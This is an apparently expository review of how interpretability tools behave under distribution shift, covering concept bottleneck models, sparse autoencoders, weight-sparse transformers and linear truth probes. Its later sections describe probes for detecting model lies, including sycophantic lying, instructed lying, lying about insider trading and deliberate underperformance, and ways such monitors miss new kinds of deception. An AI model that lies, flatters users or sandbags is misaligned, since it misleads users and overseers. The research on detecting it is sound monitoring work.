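In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) tested what happens to these extra routes when the picture changes. They used CUB's bird photographs, AwA2's photographs of 50 animal species, faces from CelebA, and CIFAR-10 with concept labels generated by CLIP. They also made versions of CUB and AwA2 with fewer concepts, keeping 22 of CUB's 112 and nine of AwA2's 85. For the main shift, they changed up to 10% of the colour values in each test picture to the minimum or maximum. This is a low-level shift because it doesn't change what the picture shows.

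They then corrected randomly chosen groups of related concepts, such as all the bill colours together. The table shows accuracy in percent on the incomplete version of CUB, first on clean and then on noisy pictures. IntCEM is a concept embedding model trained to use corrections well. ProbCBM represents each concept by a probability distribution, and a correction replaces it with a fixed vector. MixCEM is their own design. The last row shows results for a small network that received only the corrected labels and no pictures.

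| Model | None corrected | 40% corrected | 80% corrected | All corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain bottleneck | 56.5 / 5.4 | 65.4 / 23.4 | 76.4 / 64.4 | 79.6 / 79.6 |
| Hybrid model | 72.1 / 4.8 | 78.5 / 9.0 | 85.4 / 18.9 | 87.5 / 24.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 74.4 / 6.8 | 82.9 / 17.5 | 90.0 / 36.8 | 92.1 / 44.6 |
| IntCEM | 72.6 / 8.0 | 85.0 / 29.8 | 94.0 / 66.5 | 96.1 / 78.0 |
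| ProbCBM | 60.6 / 4.3 | 71.8 / 23.4 | 84.5 / 72.5 | 87.8 / 87.8 |
| MixCEM | 74.6 / 11.6 | 87.0 / 40.7 | 94.9 / 80.5 | 96.6 / 90.4 |
| Labels only | 0.5 | 18.7 | 73.9 | 87.6 |

With every listed concept corrected, the concept embedding model classified 92.1% of clean pictures correctly but only 44.6% of noisy ones. The concept values and the weights of f are the same in both cases, so the gap must come from the part of the vectors that depends on the picture. The noise had pushed that part outside the range f had learned to handle, which Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call leakage poisoning. The network given only the labels reached 87.6%, so the concept embedding model would have been more accurate on noisy pictures without using the picture.

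The size of the effect varied a lot between datasets. With CUB's complete list of concepts, the concept embedding model recovered to 96.1% on noisy pictures once all concepts were correct. With AwA2's complete list, it reached only 44.8%, while the hybrid model reached 99.3%. A complete list therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stop relying on the other route.

### What the plain bottleneck gives up

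The plain bottleneck scored 79.6% on both clean and noisy pictures after full correction. The two scores are equal because each correction sets one number to 0 or 1, and once all the numbers are set, nothing from the picture reaches f.

However, the plain bottleneck was less accurate on clean pictures. With the incomplete CUB list and no corrections, it was right on 56.5% of them, compared with 71.4% for a standard network and 74.4% for the concept embedding model. On the incomplete AwA2 list, it was 14 points behind the concept embedding model. With complete lists, the gap shrank to about six points on CUB and four on AwA2.

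Even a plain bottleneck can leak information through its scores, as in the zebra and tiger example. The plain bottlenecks in these comparisons had both stages trained together. On clean pictures with the incomplete AwA2 list, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 69.6% as the researchers corrected more concepts. The network that saw only the labels got 76.4%, so the labels contained enough information to do better. f had probably learned to use intermediate scores, which the corrections erased.

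### How MixCEM limits the leak

MixCEM tries to use the extra information on familiar pictures and drop it on unfamiliar ones. For each concept it learns two fixed vectors, c̄⁺ for "present" and c̄⁻ for "absent", which are the same for every picture. It also computes a residual, r⁺(x) or r⁻(x), from the picture x. It uses both to predict the probability p that the concept is present, and then forms

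c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) r⁺(x)

c⁻ = c̄⁻ + (1 − H(p)) r⁻(x).

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of the prediction. It is 1 when p is 0.5 and approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. A concept therefore gets none of the residual when p is 0.5, 53% of it at 0.9, and 92% at 0.99. The model then passes p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻ to f. A correction replaces p with 1 or 0 in this last step, which selects c⁺ or c⁻, but the residual inside that vector is still weighted according to the original p.

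The training loss adds up the error on the answer, the error on the concepts, and f's error when it receives only the fixed vectors for the true concepts. The last term prepares f to work without residuals. Training also deletes residuals at random. Afterwards, the researchers usually rescale the concept probabilities using held-out source pictures to reduce the model's overconfidence.

The last loss term seems to matter most. When its weight was small, corrections helped less on both clean and noisy pictures. Removing the random deletion made little difference on the incomplete CUB list, but it clearly hurt on CelebA.

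MixCEM was about as accurate as the concept embedding model on clean pictures and far more accurate on noisy ones after correction. With the incomplete AwA2 list, it reached 83.7% on noisy pictures, compared with 35.5% for the concept embedding model and 42.1% for IntCEM. On CelebA the figures were 62.5%, 11.8% and 33.2%. ProbCBM, which also uses fixed vectors after a correction, was closer to MixCEM, at 75.6% on AwA2 and 63.0% on CelebA. With the incomplete CUB and AwA2 lists, MixCEM's lead over ProbCBM on noisy pictures was largest when 40% of the concept groups had been corrected, at about 17 and 16 points.

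Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found similar results with other shifts. When they shrank pictures to a quarter of their size, MixCEM's accuracy after full correction was up to about 20 points higher than the concept embedding model's and IntCEM's. They also trained models to judge the sum of 11 handwritten digits, with only five of the digits as concepts, and then tested them on photographed house numbers. After full correction, MixCEM's AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100) was about 31 points higher than the concept embedding model's and about 3 points higher than ProbCBM's.

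These methods help little unless a person corrects the concepts. MixCEM classified 11.6% of the noisy CUB pictures correctly with no corrections, and still fewer than half with 40% of the concept groups corrected.

The results after full correction also make every model look too good on CUB and AwA2, because all pictures of one species share a single list of labels. Copying the whole list comes close to telling the model the species, and the network that saw only the complete list classified every picture correctly on both datasets. A real birdwatcher would describe the bird in the picture, including any missing or unusual features, and could make mistakes.

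### When a confident error keeps the residual

MixCEM's protection depends on the model's predictions being uncertain for unfamiliar pictures. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found higher entropy on noisy CUB pictures, but Nado and colleagues found that corrupted pictures often make networks overconfident. Rescaling the probabilities on source pictures doesn't ensure that they are well calibrated for shifted ones.

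Suppose MixCEM gives "black wings" a probability of 0.99 on a picture of a brown bird. The formula then keeps 92% of the residual. A person can correct the concept to "absent", but the vector for "absent" contains 92% of its own residual, computed from the same unfamiliar picture. Rare concepts could cause the same problem even when the model predicts them correctly. If a model has learned to give "purple bill" a probability near 0 on almost every picture, it may do the same on a noisy one and keep most of the residual.

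Sharp images with misleading content are a harder case than noisy ones, because their quality may not make the model unsure. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated Koh and colleagues' test with birds on new backgrounds. With the complete concept list and no corrections, MixCEM was less accurate than ProbCBM, the plain bottleneck and the hybrid model. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that fixed representations keep background information away from f. The result is consistent with MixCEM making confident predictions that let the residuals through, but doesn't prove that this happened. With the incomplete list, MixCEM did better than all three models.

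They also note that nobody can correct a concept if the shift makes it unreadable to the expert too, and that when the concept list is incomplete, full correction doesn't always bring accuracy back to its level on clean pictures. For CUB, accuracy after full correction is 90.4%, against 96.6% on clean pictures (see the table).

### Criticism and later work

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment on noisy pictures. Later papers instead disagree about whether leakage is a problem at all.

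In the 2026 paper, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that accurate models need some leakage whenever the concept list is incomplete, and that this leakage can be benign under two conditions. The extra part of the representation must hold the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and the part that a correction changes must hold the information about each concept. To encourage this, the training loss includes the error after full correction. A hybrid model trained this way, with 22 concepts and 500 unnamed entries, reached 73.3% on incomplete CUB, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and its accuracy rose as concepts were corrected. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five entries with the largest weights for each species, compared with 2.0 without the extra loss term.

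These results address whether f uses the concepts on familiar pictures. The paper accepts that leakage may severely weaken interventions under distribution shift, and doesn't try to refute this concern.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that the two conditions don't guarantee that corrections help. They construct cases in which the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely, yet correcting the concept increases the expected error by an arbitrarily large amount. This can happen because f may have learned to combine a faulty concept score with the extra information, and fixing only the score breaks the combination.

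They also point out that people will usually correct a few concepts, not hundreds. Even without leakage, correcting only some of the wrong concepts can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose a model subtracts its "forked tail" score from its "yellow bill" score and answers "gull" if the result is at least 0. For one gull, both scores should be 0 but the model gives 1 for each, so the result is 0 and the answer is right. If a person corrects only the bill, the result is −1 and the answer becomes wrong. Correcting the tail as well brings the result back to 0 and makes the answer right again.

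Verghese and colleagues found that training on full correction reduces the harm once all concepts are corrected but doesn't reliably prevent it when only some are. They add a penalty whenever one more correction increases the error, and report that training with both makes harm from partial correction much rarer and smaller. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalizes excess information in the concept representations. The accuracy of its models rises steadily with each corrected group of concepts, while that of jointly trained bottlenecks dips partway through. Harm from partial correction could matter more on shifted pictures, because a model that gets many concepts wrong at once has more errors that happen to cancel until some are corrected.

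Another approach, in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026), narrows the extra route. The model has a small set of formulas that use only the concepts, and the picture determines how much weight each formula gets. A person can read all the formulas in advance, but an unfamiliar picture could still lead the model to give weight to the wrong one, and correcting the concepts wouldn't change those weights.

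People can also intervene by deleting a concept. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* tests this on photographs in which, for example, beds appear mostly with cats in training and with dogs in the test. When the misleading concepts were set to zero without retraining, a linear bottleneck model's accuracy fell sharply. Its final weights had been fitted with those concepts available, so removing them added another mismatch between training and test.

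## Tests of sparse feature dictionaries and interpretable language models

The designers of a concept bottleneck model usually choose its concepts before training. A sparse autoencoder instead learns thousands of directions, called features, from a language model's recorded activations. Together, these features form the autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the text that activates it most strongly.

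A dictionary usually has many more directions than an activation has entries, because language models seem to represent more features than they have dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory of this arrangement, called superposition. The directions have to overlap, so a reading along one also picks up some of the others. The features can be separated only because any one text contains few of them.

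The autoencoder has two parts. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual form of the encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature scores z:

z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the scores:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

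‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the sum of the scores, which pushes most of them to zero. Top-K versions replace this penalty by keeping only the k highest scores for each input.

All of these weights stay fixed after training. With ReLU, each feature is a linear probe with a threshold at zero. Suppose a feature's value before the ReLU is −0.2 on ordinary text, and a shift adds the same vector to every activation, raising that value to 0.1. The feature then switches on for all of this text, whether or not the text relates to the feature's name.

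### Features that always occur together

Reconstruction can't separate two features that always occur together in training. Suppose "tree" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "sidewalk" adds (0, 1), and every training text mentions both, so every activation is (1, 1). Two separate features reconstruct this perfectly with scores of 1 each, a total of 2. A single feature in the direction (1, 1)/√2 does so with a score of 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favours it. If a text seen after training mentions a tree without a sidewalk, its activation is (1, 0). The combined feature then scores 0.71, and the decoder outputs (0.5, 0.5), an equal mix of the "tree" and "sidewalk" vectors.

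The example comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, who call the combined feature "sidewalktree". They explain that a dictionary won't learn this feature if some training texts mention a tree alone, because it would then need a "no sidewalk" feature to correct the combined one, and separate "tree" and "sidewalk" features would be more efficient. They prove that, under idealized conditions, a dictionary with m features recovers every feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common. One condition is that each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others. A concept that was rare in the training text may therefore have no feature of its own, even if it is common when the model is used.

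To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on different collections of text, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and others that were not. They counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. Between 26% and 59% of the feature directions matched across collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components, the directions of largest variance. Features common in both collections were more likely to match. The data doesn't account for all the unmatched directions, since dictionaries can also differ when only the random starting point changes. Peng and colleagues used embedding models and did not test whether a feature's name still fitted on new text.

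### Familiar concepts in new combinations

The tests with altered bird images showed that image models can fail when familiar attributes appear in new combinations. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on sparse feature dictionaries, using artificial activations so that they knew the correct answer.

Each concept had a random direction, and each activation was a sum of a few of these directions, scaled by strengths drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. There were more concepts than dimensions; one setting had 100 concepts in 47 dimensions, with 10 concepts active at a time. The task was to tell whether the first concept's strength was above 0.5.

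Whenever the first concept was active, its companions came from the first half of the list in training and from the second half in the test. The training data included every concept, so only the combinations were new. A method could do well in training by detecting the usual companions, but this would not work in the test.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder with an older method, sparse coding. Sparse coding has no trained encoder. For each activation it searches for the scores z that minimize

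½‖h − W_dec z‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|,

so the result depends only on that activation and the dictionary. They tried it with the true dictionary and with one learned from the data. For the dictionary methods, they fitted the same kind of simple classifier to the scores.

With the true dictionary, sparse coding classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, even with 10,000 concepts, so the information was still in the activations. With a learned dictionary and up to 500 concepts, its accuracy was 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. Scores from sparse autoencoders did not consistently outperform the probe at any size.

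More training data helped sparse coding but not the autoencoders. With 100 concepts, the correlation between sparse coding's concept scores and the true scores rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 once the method had 1,000 training examples.

The autoencoder's failure could have come from its encoder or its dictionary, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the dictionary and replaced the encoder with sparse coding, which made little difference. Sparse coding worked almost perfectly with the true dictionary, so the main problem was that the autoencoder had learned the wrong directions. The encoder can also fail by itself. In a small example with three concepts in two dimensions, even an autoencoder that learned from the true concept scores failed on the one pair of concepts it had not seen.

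Sparse coding had the same problem at larger sizes. With 5,000 concepts, its learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and its accuracy fell below the probe's. Real language models presumably have far more concepts. Their activations may also not be exact sums of a few directions, which would make the problem even harder.

The experiments on real language models did not test new combinations, because no public text benchmark holds out known combinations of concepts. On eight ordinary text classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, a probe on the raw activations 95.6%, and a Top-K autoencoder 94.6%. These figures measure performance on familiar kinds of text and don't show whether any feature kept its meaning.

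### Realigning a dictionary with shifted activations

A dictionary can also fail because the activations move away from the directions it covers. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure this by comparing two subspaces. One contains the r directions in which the target activations are largest on average, and the other contains the r main directions of the dictionary. With Π_target and Π_dict as the matrices that project onto these subspaces, they define the faithfulness gap as

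Δ = ‖Π_target − Π_dict‖.

They prove that the avoidable part of the error from projecting activations onto the dictionary's subspace lies between two multiples of Δ². For example, suppose activations have two entries, with a mean square of 9 in one direction and 1 in the perpendicular direction, and the dictionary covers only the first. The projection then loses 1 of the total 10. If a shift rotates the activations by 30 degrees, the loss rises to 3.

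Lim and colleagues confirmed this pattern in a small artificial network. As they made the shift stronger, both the gap and the reconstruction error of the original dictionary grew steadily. (This is also why a high reconstruction error can serve as a warning that an input is unusual.)

However, the gap doesn't measure whether individual features still match their names. Swapping the directions of "tree" and "sidewalk" would leave the subspace, and therefore Δ, unchanged.

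Their method reduces the gap using about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the target data. It first rotates the dictionary onto the target subspace, choosing the rotation that changes the dictionary least. It then refits the decoder to reconstruct the new activations, with penalties for leaving the subspace or moving far from the rotated dictionary. This took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 2.9 seconds for Pythia-1.4B, while retraining a dictionary on 100 million tokens took between 39 minutes and about 4 hours.

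The adaptation doesn't change the encoder, so every feature keeps the same score on every input, and a monitor that uses those scores would make the same mistakes. The method can only change what a feature contributes to the reconstructed activation, and therefore the effect researchers attribute to it. In one example, GPT-2 was about to predict "American". With the original decoder, the three leading features together appeared to push the prediction away from nationality words (−0.55), but with the adapted decoder they appeared to push it towards them (+1.39).

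Lim and colleagues tested faithfulness by removing the 32 most important features and measuring how far the model's score for its prediction fell. A larger fall suggests that the explanation identified features the model relies on. On prompts designed to provoke false statements, the adaptation increased this effect in GPT-2 from 0.74 to 0.96, on a normalized scale. But a smaller gap doesn't always mean a more faithful explanation. The rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0 but lowered the effect to 0.44, while refitting alone left a gap of 5.88 and raised the effect to 0.85.

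The test also somewhat favours the method. A refitted decoder may account for more of each activation with the same 32 features, so removing them takes away more of the activation even if their names fit no better. The improvement was small on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, where the effect rose from 0.789 to 0.794.

### General dictionaries on specialized text

One of Lim and colleagues' three target datasets consists of financial filings, which differ from general web text in vocabulary and structure. For each dictionary, the table gives the effect of removing the top 32 features (higher is better) and the change in the model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the real activation (closer to zero is better). A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input to one part of the network and reconstructs that part's output.

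| Model and dictionary | Original | Retrained on filings | Original plus extra features | Realigned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small, autoencoder | 0.667 / 0.0089 | 0.797 / 0.0065 | 0.650 / 0.0098 | 0.809 / 0.0037 |
| Pythia-1.4B, autoencoder | 1.690 / 0.0170 | 1.848 / 0.0261 | 1.598 / 0.0152 | 1.946 / 0.0098 |
| GPT-2 Small, transcoder | 1.025 / 0.0201 | 1.034 / 0.0015 | 1.542 / 0.0072 | 1.618 / 0.0009 |
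| Pythia-1.4B, transcoder | 0.828 / 0.0300 | 0.821 / 0.0329 | 1.297 / 0.0296 | 1.652 / 0.0230 |

The original dictionaries did not fail on the filings, where the largest loss change was 0.0300. A change of that size means that the probability of the correct next token changed by about 3% on average. In three of the four rows, the original dictionary's loss change was smaller on the filings than on recent web text. Filings contain a lot of standard wording, which may make them easier to predict.

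Retraining on the filings did not always help. For the Pythia transcoder, it made both numbers slightly worse, so the unfamiliar text can't be the only reason for the original's low score. The fourth column shows the result of keeping the original features unchanged and adding a second dictionary trained on what they fail to reconstruct. This improved the removal effect only for the transcoders.

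These comparisons don't include the dictionaries' scores on their own training text, so they show which one worked best on filings but not how much the original's performance dropped. They also don't test whether a feature named "interest rates" still responded to interest rates.

Other evidence on specialized text is mixed. Reviewing earlier work, Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on general data often failed to find concepts that carried over to other domains, while dictionaries for medicine and pathology had more stable features. A good score on a standard test is also weak evidence that a feature is named correctly. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests.

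### A language model with named concepts

Some developers build named concepts into the language model itself. Guide Labs announced such a model, with eight billion parameters, in *Steerling-8B* (2026) and described its training in a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*.

Guide Labs first trained an annotator to label text with more than 33,000 concepts, and used it on over a trillion tokens. The language model has a concept layer just before its output. The layer replaces the activation h with

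h̄ = Σ kᵢKᵢ + û + ε,

where kᵢ is the score of named concept i at that token and Kᵢ is its direction. The vector û represents features that the model discovers without labels, and ε is whatever remains. The last step to the output is linear, so the contributions of the concepts, û and ε to each possible next token add up exactly. This holds for any input, including an unfamiliar one. But it doesn't show that kᵢ still tracks concept i, and, as in the hybrid bottleneck models, information can bypass the named concepts through û and ε.

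The annotator labels whole passages, which Guide Labs calls chunks, and doesn't mark which words express the concept. Training therefore combines the scores of a concept over the tokens t in a chunk into

1 − Π (1 − kᵢ,ₜ),

the probability that the concept appears at least once if the tokens are independent. Suppose the training chunks that mention dosage are exactly the ones that mention side effects. A "dosage" score that responds only to words about side effects could then match the concept labels perfectly. This is the sidewalktree problem again, even though each concept has its own label.

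The formula also makes the combined score depend on chunk length. If every token scores 0.01, the combined score is 0.39 for a 50-token chunk and 0.87 for a 200-token chunk. A monitor with a fixed threshold on this score could therefore raise more false alarms on text with longer chunks.

Guide Labs measured how well the scores predict concepts in held-out chunks, but the labels for those chunks came from the same annotation process as the training labels. If the annotator confuses two concepts in both sets, the model can learn the confusion and still do well. Another measure checks whether each concept's direction favours related words in the output. It depends only on the model's weights, so it would give the same result whatever text the model received.

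Steerling-8B's average score on benchmarks of task performance was within about 10% of that of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. No published test appears to have checked whether its concept scores match human labels on text unlike its training data.

### Transformers with few connections

Another approach is to give a language model so few connections that people can trace them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

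They then looked for the smallest part of a model, called a circuit, that could do a simple task such as closing a quotation with the right mark. To test a candidate, they replaced the activations outside it with their averages over the training data, another frozen statistic. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction loss.

One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Gao and colleagues describe one of its activations as the nesting depth of the list. The model computes this activation by averaging an open-bracket signal over all the preceding tokens, then compares it with a threshold. To use our own numbers, suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens gives an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one gives 0.1, so the model classifies both correctly. If the nested list grows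 to 40 tokens, the average drops to 0.05 and the model treats it as flat. If a comment before the flat list adds one stray open bracket, the average rises to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the model treats the list as nested.

Gao and colleagues predicted both failures from the circuit and found them in the full model. Very long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. This experiment is the closest that work on these models comes to a test on unusual inputs. The "nesting depth" activation fails the reference test because it measures the density of open brackets. But the researchers could predict where the name would stop being accurate because they knew how the model computes the activation. They could not have predicted this from a high score on familiar lists.

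Most circuits have not had this kind of test. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) replicated the main results but found evidence that the circuits do not match the model's actual computations. Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested descriptions of when single weights matter. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had another language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is *import* or *from*". They then switched the weight on only where the rule applied and checked whether this restored the model's performance on new text.

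Their strictest test used ten further samples of text. The rules held up for 15.0% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. In the ordinary models, the rules had held up for 9.0% and 5.0% of these weights on a single new sample, so many of the rules failed without any distribution shift.

All the samples came from the kind of text used to write the rules, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim leave distribution shift to later work. They ran Gao and colleagues' Python model on other text, where its prediction loss rose from 2.34 on code to 3.70 on English stories and 4.50 on French Wikipedia, but they did not test the rules on the stories or the Wikipedia text.

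## Experiments that train a probe on one dataset and test it on another

Researchers choose the concept a linear probe should detect before training it, whereas they name a feature in a sparse dictionary after training, from the text that activates it. To train a probe, they take labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and fit weights w and an offset b so that the score w · h + b is high for the activations h of true statements and low for those of false ones.

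Most of the experiments below do this with logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and chooses w and b to minimize

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²,

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The first term penalizes confident mistakes. The second keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to rely on chance patterns in the training examples.

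Two simpler methods compute w without a search. A difference-of-means probe sets w to the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. Linear discriminant analysis multiplies this difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which has the same effect as whitening the activations first.

### What a transfer test can show

A transfer test freezes the probe's direction w and offset b and uses them to score a second dataset. Researchers usually report AUROC, which measures only how well the scores rank examples, so an outdated offset or threshold doesn't affect it. If AUROC falls, w separates the two groups less well on the second dataset, though another direction may still work, as one did after Duan's model updates.

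A high AUROC can be misleading if the two datasets share a shortcut. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, collected honest answers and lies about geography, science and history, using 12 facts from each subject. A probe trained on any one subject separated lies from honest answers perfectly in the other two. But every lie followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template. *Rift* suggests a stricter test of training on one format of deception and testing on another.

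One way to check for such shortcuts is to train a classifier on the statements' wording instead of the model's activations, then test it the same way. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) did this for the truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. When the training statements compared numbers and the test statements translated Spanish words, the wording-only classifier's accuracy was 0.49, which is chance, while the published probes reached 0.97. Surface wording therefore can't explain the probes' accuracy on this test.

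### The early dispute over truth probes

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a language model's activations to predict whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that such probes failed on simple changes such as negation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark took this failure to mean that the probes might have learned something that only correlated with truth in the training data.

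A probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain" could separate true from false by whether the two place names belong together. It would then score "Paris is not in Spain" as false, even though the statement is true, because Paris and Spain don't belong together. Adding negated statements to the training data would rule out this shortcut. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found that doing so helps separate a general truth direction from one that depends on whether the statement is negated.

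*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that truth probes tested on medical questions failed under negation and a change of corpus, but that the truth direction stayed largely intact between formal and informal language.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested transfer across many more kinds of data. They collected true and false claims of five kinds:

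- **definitional:** "A triangle has three sides"
- **empirical:** "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- **logical:** "If a = b and b = c, then a equals c"
- **fictional:** "Peter Pan can fly"
- **ethical:** whether an action, such as telling a jury the truth, is wrong

Each kind had about 1,200 examples, except the ethical one, which had 4,000. For most of them, the user asked Llama-3.3-70B for a fact, and the researchers inserted the claim as the model's answer. They averaged the layer 33 activations over the answer's tokens and fitted a logistic regression probe to the averages.

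They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a multiple-choice science question to find out its own answer, then asked again after a made-up expert had said which answer they believed was right. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. In the honest examples, the expert favoured the model's original answer. The model therefore agreed with the expert in both the lies and the honest examples, so a probe could not succeed by detecting agreement.

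In the second dataset, the user expects false statements instead of true ones. The prompt is "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", so a true statement goes against the request and counts as the lie.

Within each dataset, probes had an AUROC above 0.95. They transferred well among the five kinds of truth; for example, a probe trained on definitional claims scored 0.99 on empirical ones. They also transferred to some earlier deception benchmarks, in which a model lies about insider trading or deliberately underperforms. On the two new lying datasets, they scored about 0.55, little better than chance.

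The inverted dataset shows why a label needs an exact definition. A probe that detected only literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 on this dataset, because it would rank nearly all the examples backwards, while a probe that detected only whether the model was defying the user's expectation would score near 1. The probes trained on ordinary truth scored between these extremes. A probe trained on the inverted dataset scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, or 0.72 with its sign reversed. Its "honest" training examples were false statements, so it had presumably learned in part to give falsehoods a high score.

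The sycophancy result is harder to explain. The science questions are more difficult than the simple claims and come in a different format, which might account for some of the drop. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, or only those it had answered confidently, so the model not knowing the answers is unlikely to explain the drop. They did not isolate the effect of the format.

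A probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well on each one as the best probe trained on a single dataset. So there is a direction that works for every kind of truth and lying in these datasets, even though training on one kind doesn't find it. Ying and colleagues also found directions that work for only one kind. After they removed the shared directions from the activations, they trained new probes that were accurate on their own kind of data and close to chance on the others. A probe trained on one dataset can therefore mix general and specific directions, and its accuracy on that dataset doesn't show how much it relies on each.

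The combined probe was trained on labelled examples of every kind of lie in the test, so its success does not guarantee that a broadly trained probe will detect a new kind. Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that is as diverse as possible, but warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

### Why the covariance matters

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the directions of probes trained on different datasets. Ordinary cosine similarity was a poor guide. They replaced it with

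cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data.

Suppose two probes have weights w_A = (1, 10) and w_B = (1, −10). Their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.98, so they seem nearly opposite. But if the first entry of the activations has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 0.0004, their weighted similarity is +0.98. The probes differ only in their weight on the second entry, which hardly varies, so they give almost the same scores. The activations Ying and colleagues studied had 8,192 entries but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so two probes could differ along many other directions with little effect on their scores.

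Across pairs of datasets, the weighted similarity between the source probe and a probe trained on the target data accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, found R² values above 0.93 for three models and 24 datasets, including some that had nothing to do with truth. They also explain why the relationship is nearly a straight line. Let s be the gap between the average scores of the two classes on the target data, measured in standard deviations within a class. If the classes are equally common and their scores are bell-shaped,

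AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the target-trained probe separates the classes very well, the weighted similarity approaches

s / √(4 + s²).

These formulas give an AUROC of 0.76 and a similarity of 0.45 for s = 1, and 0.92 and 0.71 respectively for s = 2. Both quantities level off as s grows, and their curves have such similar shapes that AUROC stays close to 0.5 + 0.56 × similarity over most of the range.

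The linear fit depends on these conditions. R² fell to 0.79 when the reference was a difference-of-means probe, and to 0.84 in simulations with very unequal class sizes.

The weighted similarity can help explain why a probe failed, but it is of limited use for predicting failure in advance. A developer can estimate Σ from unlabelled target data, but calculating the similarity also requires a probe trained on labelled target data. With those labels, the developer could measure the old probe's AUROC directly. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that future work could find the target direction without labels.

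A developer with two probes for the same concept, trained on different datasets, can still get a partial warning from unlabelled data. Under the assumptions above, if both probes have an AUROC of at least 0.97 on the new data, their scores must have a correlation of at least 0.28. A lower correlation means at least one probe's AUROC has fallen below 0.97. A high correlation is less informative, since both probes may rely on the same shortcut. The calculation also assumes that the two classes are equally common, but lies are presumably rare in ordinary use.

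### Base models and chat models

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with the base models they were built from. They fitted new probes to each model, with a stronger penalty on large weights than before. Probes trained on ordinary truth and tested on sycophantic lying reached an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 0.74 and 0.59.

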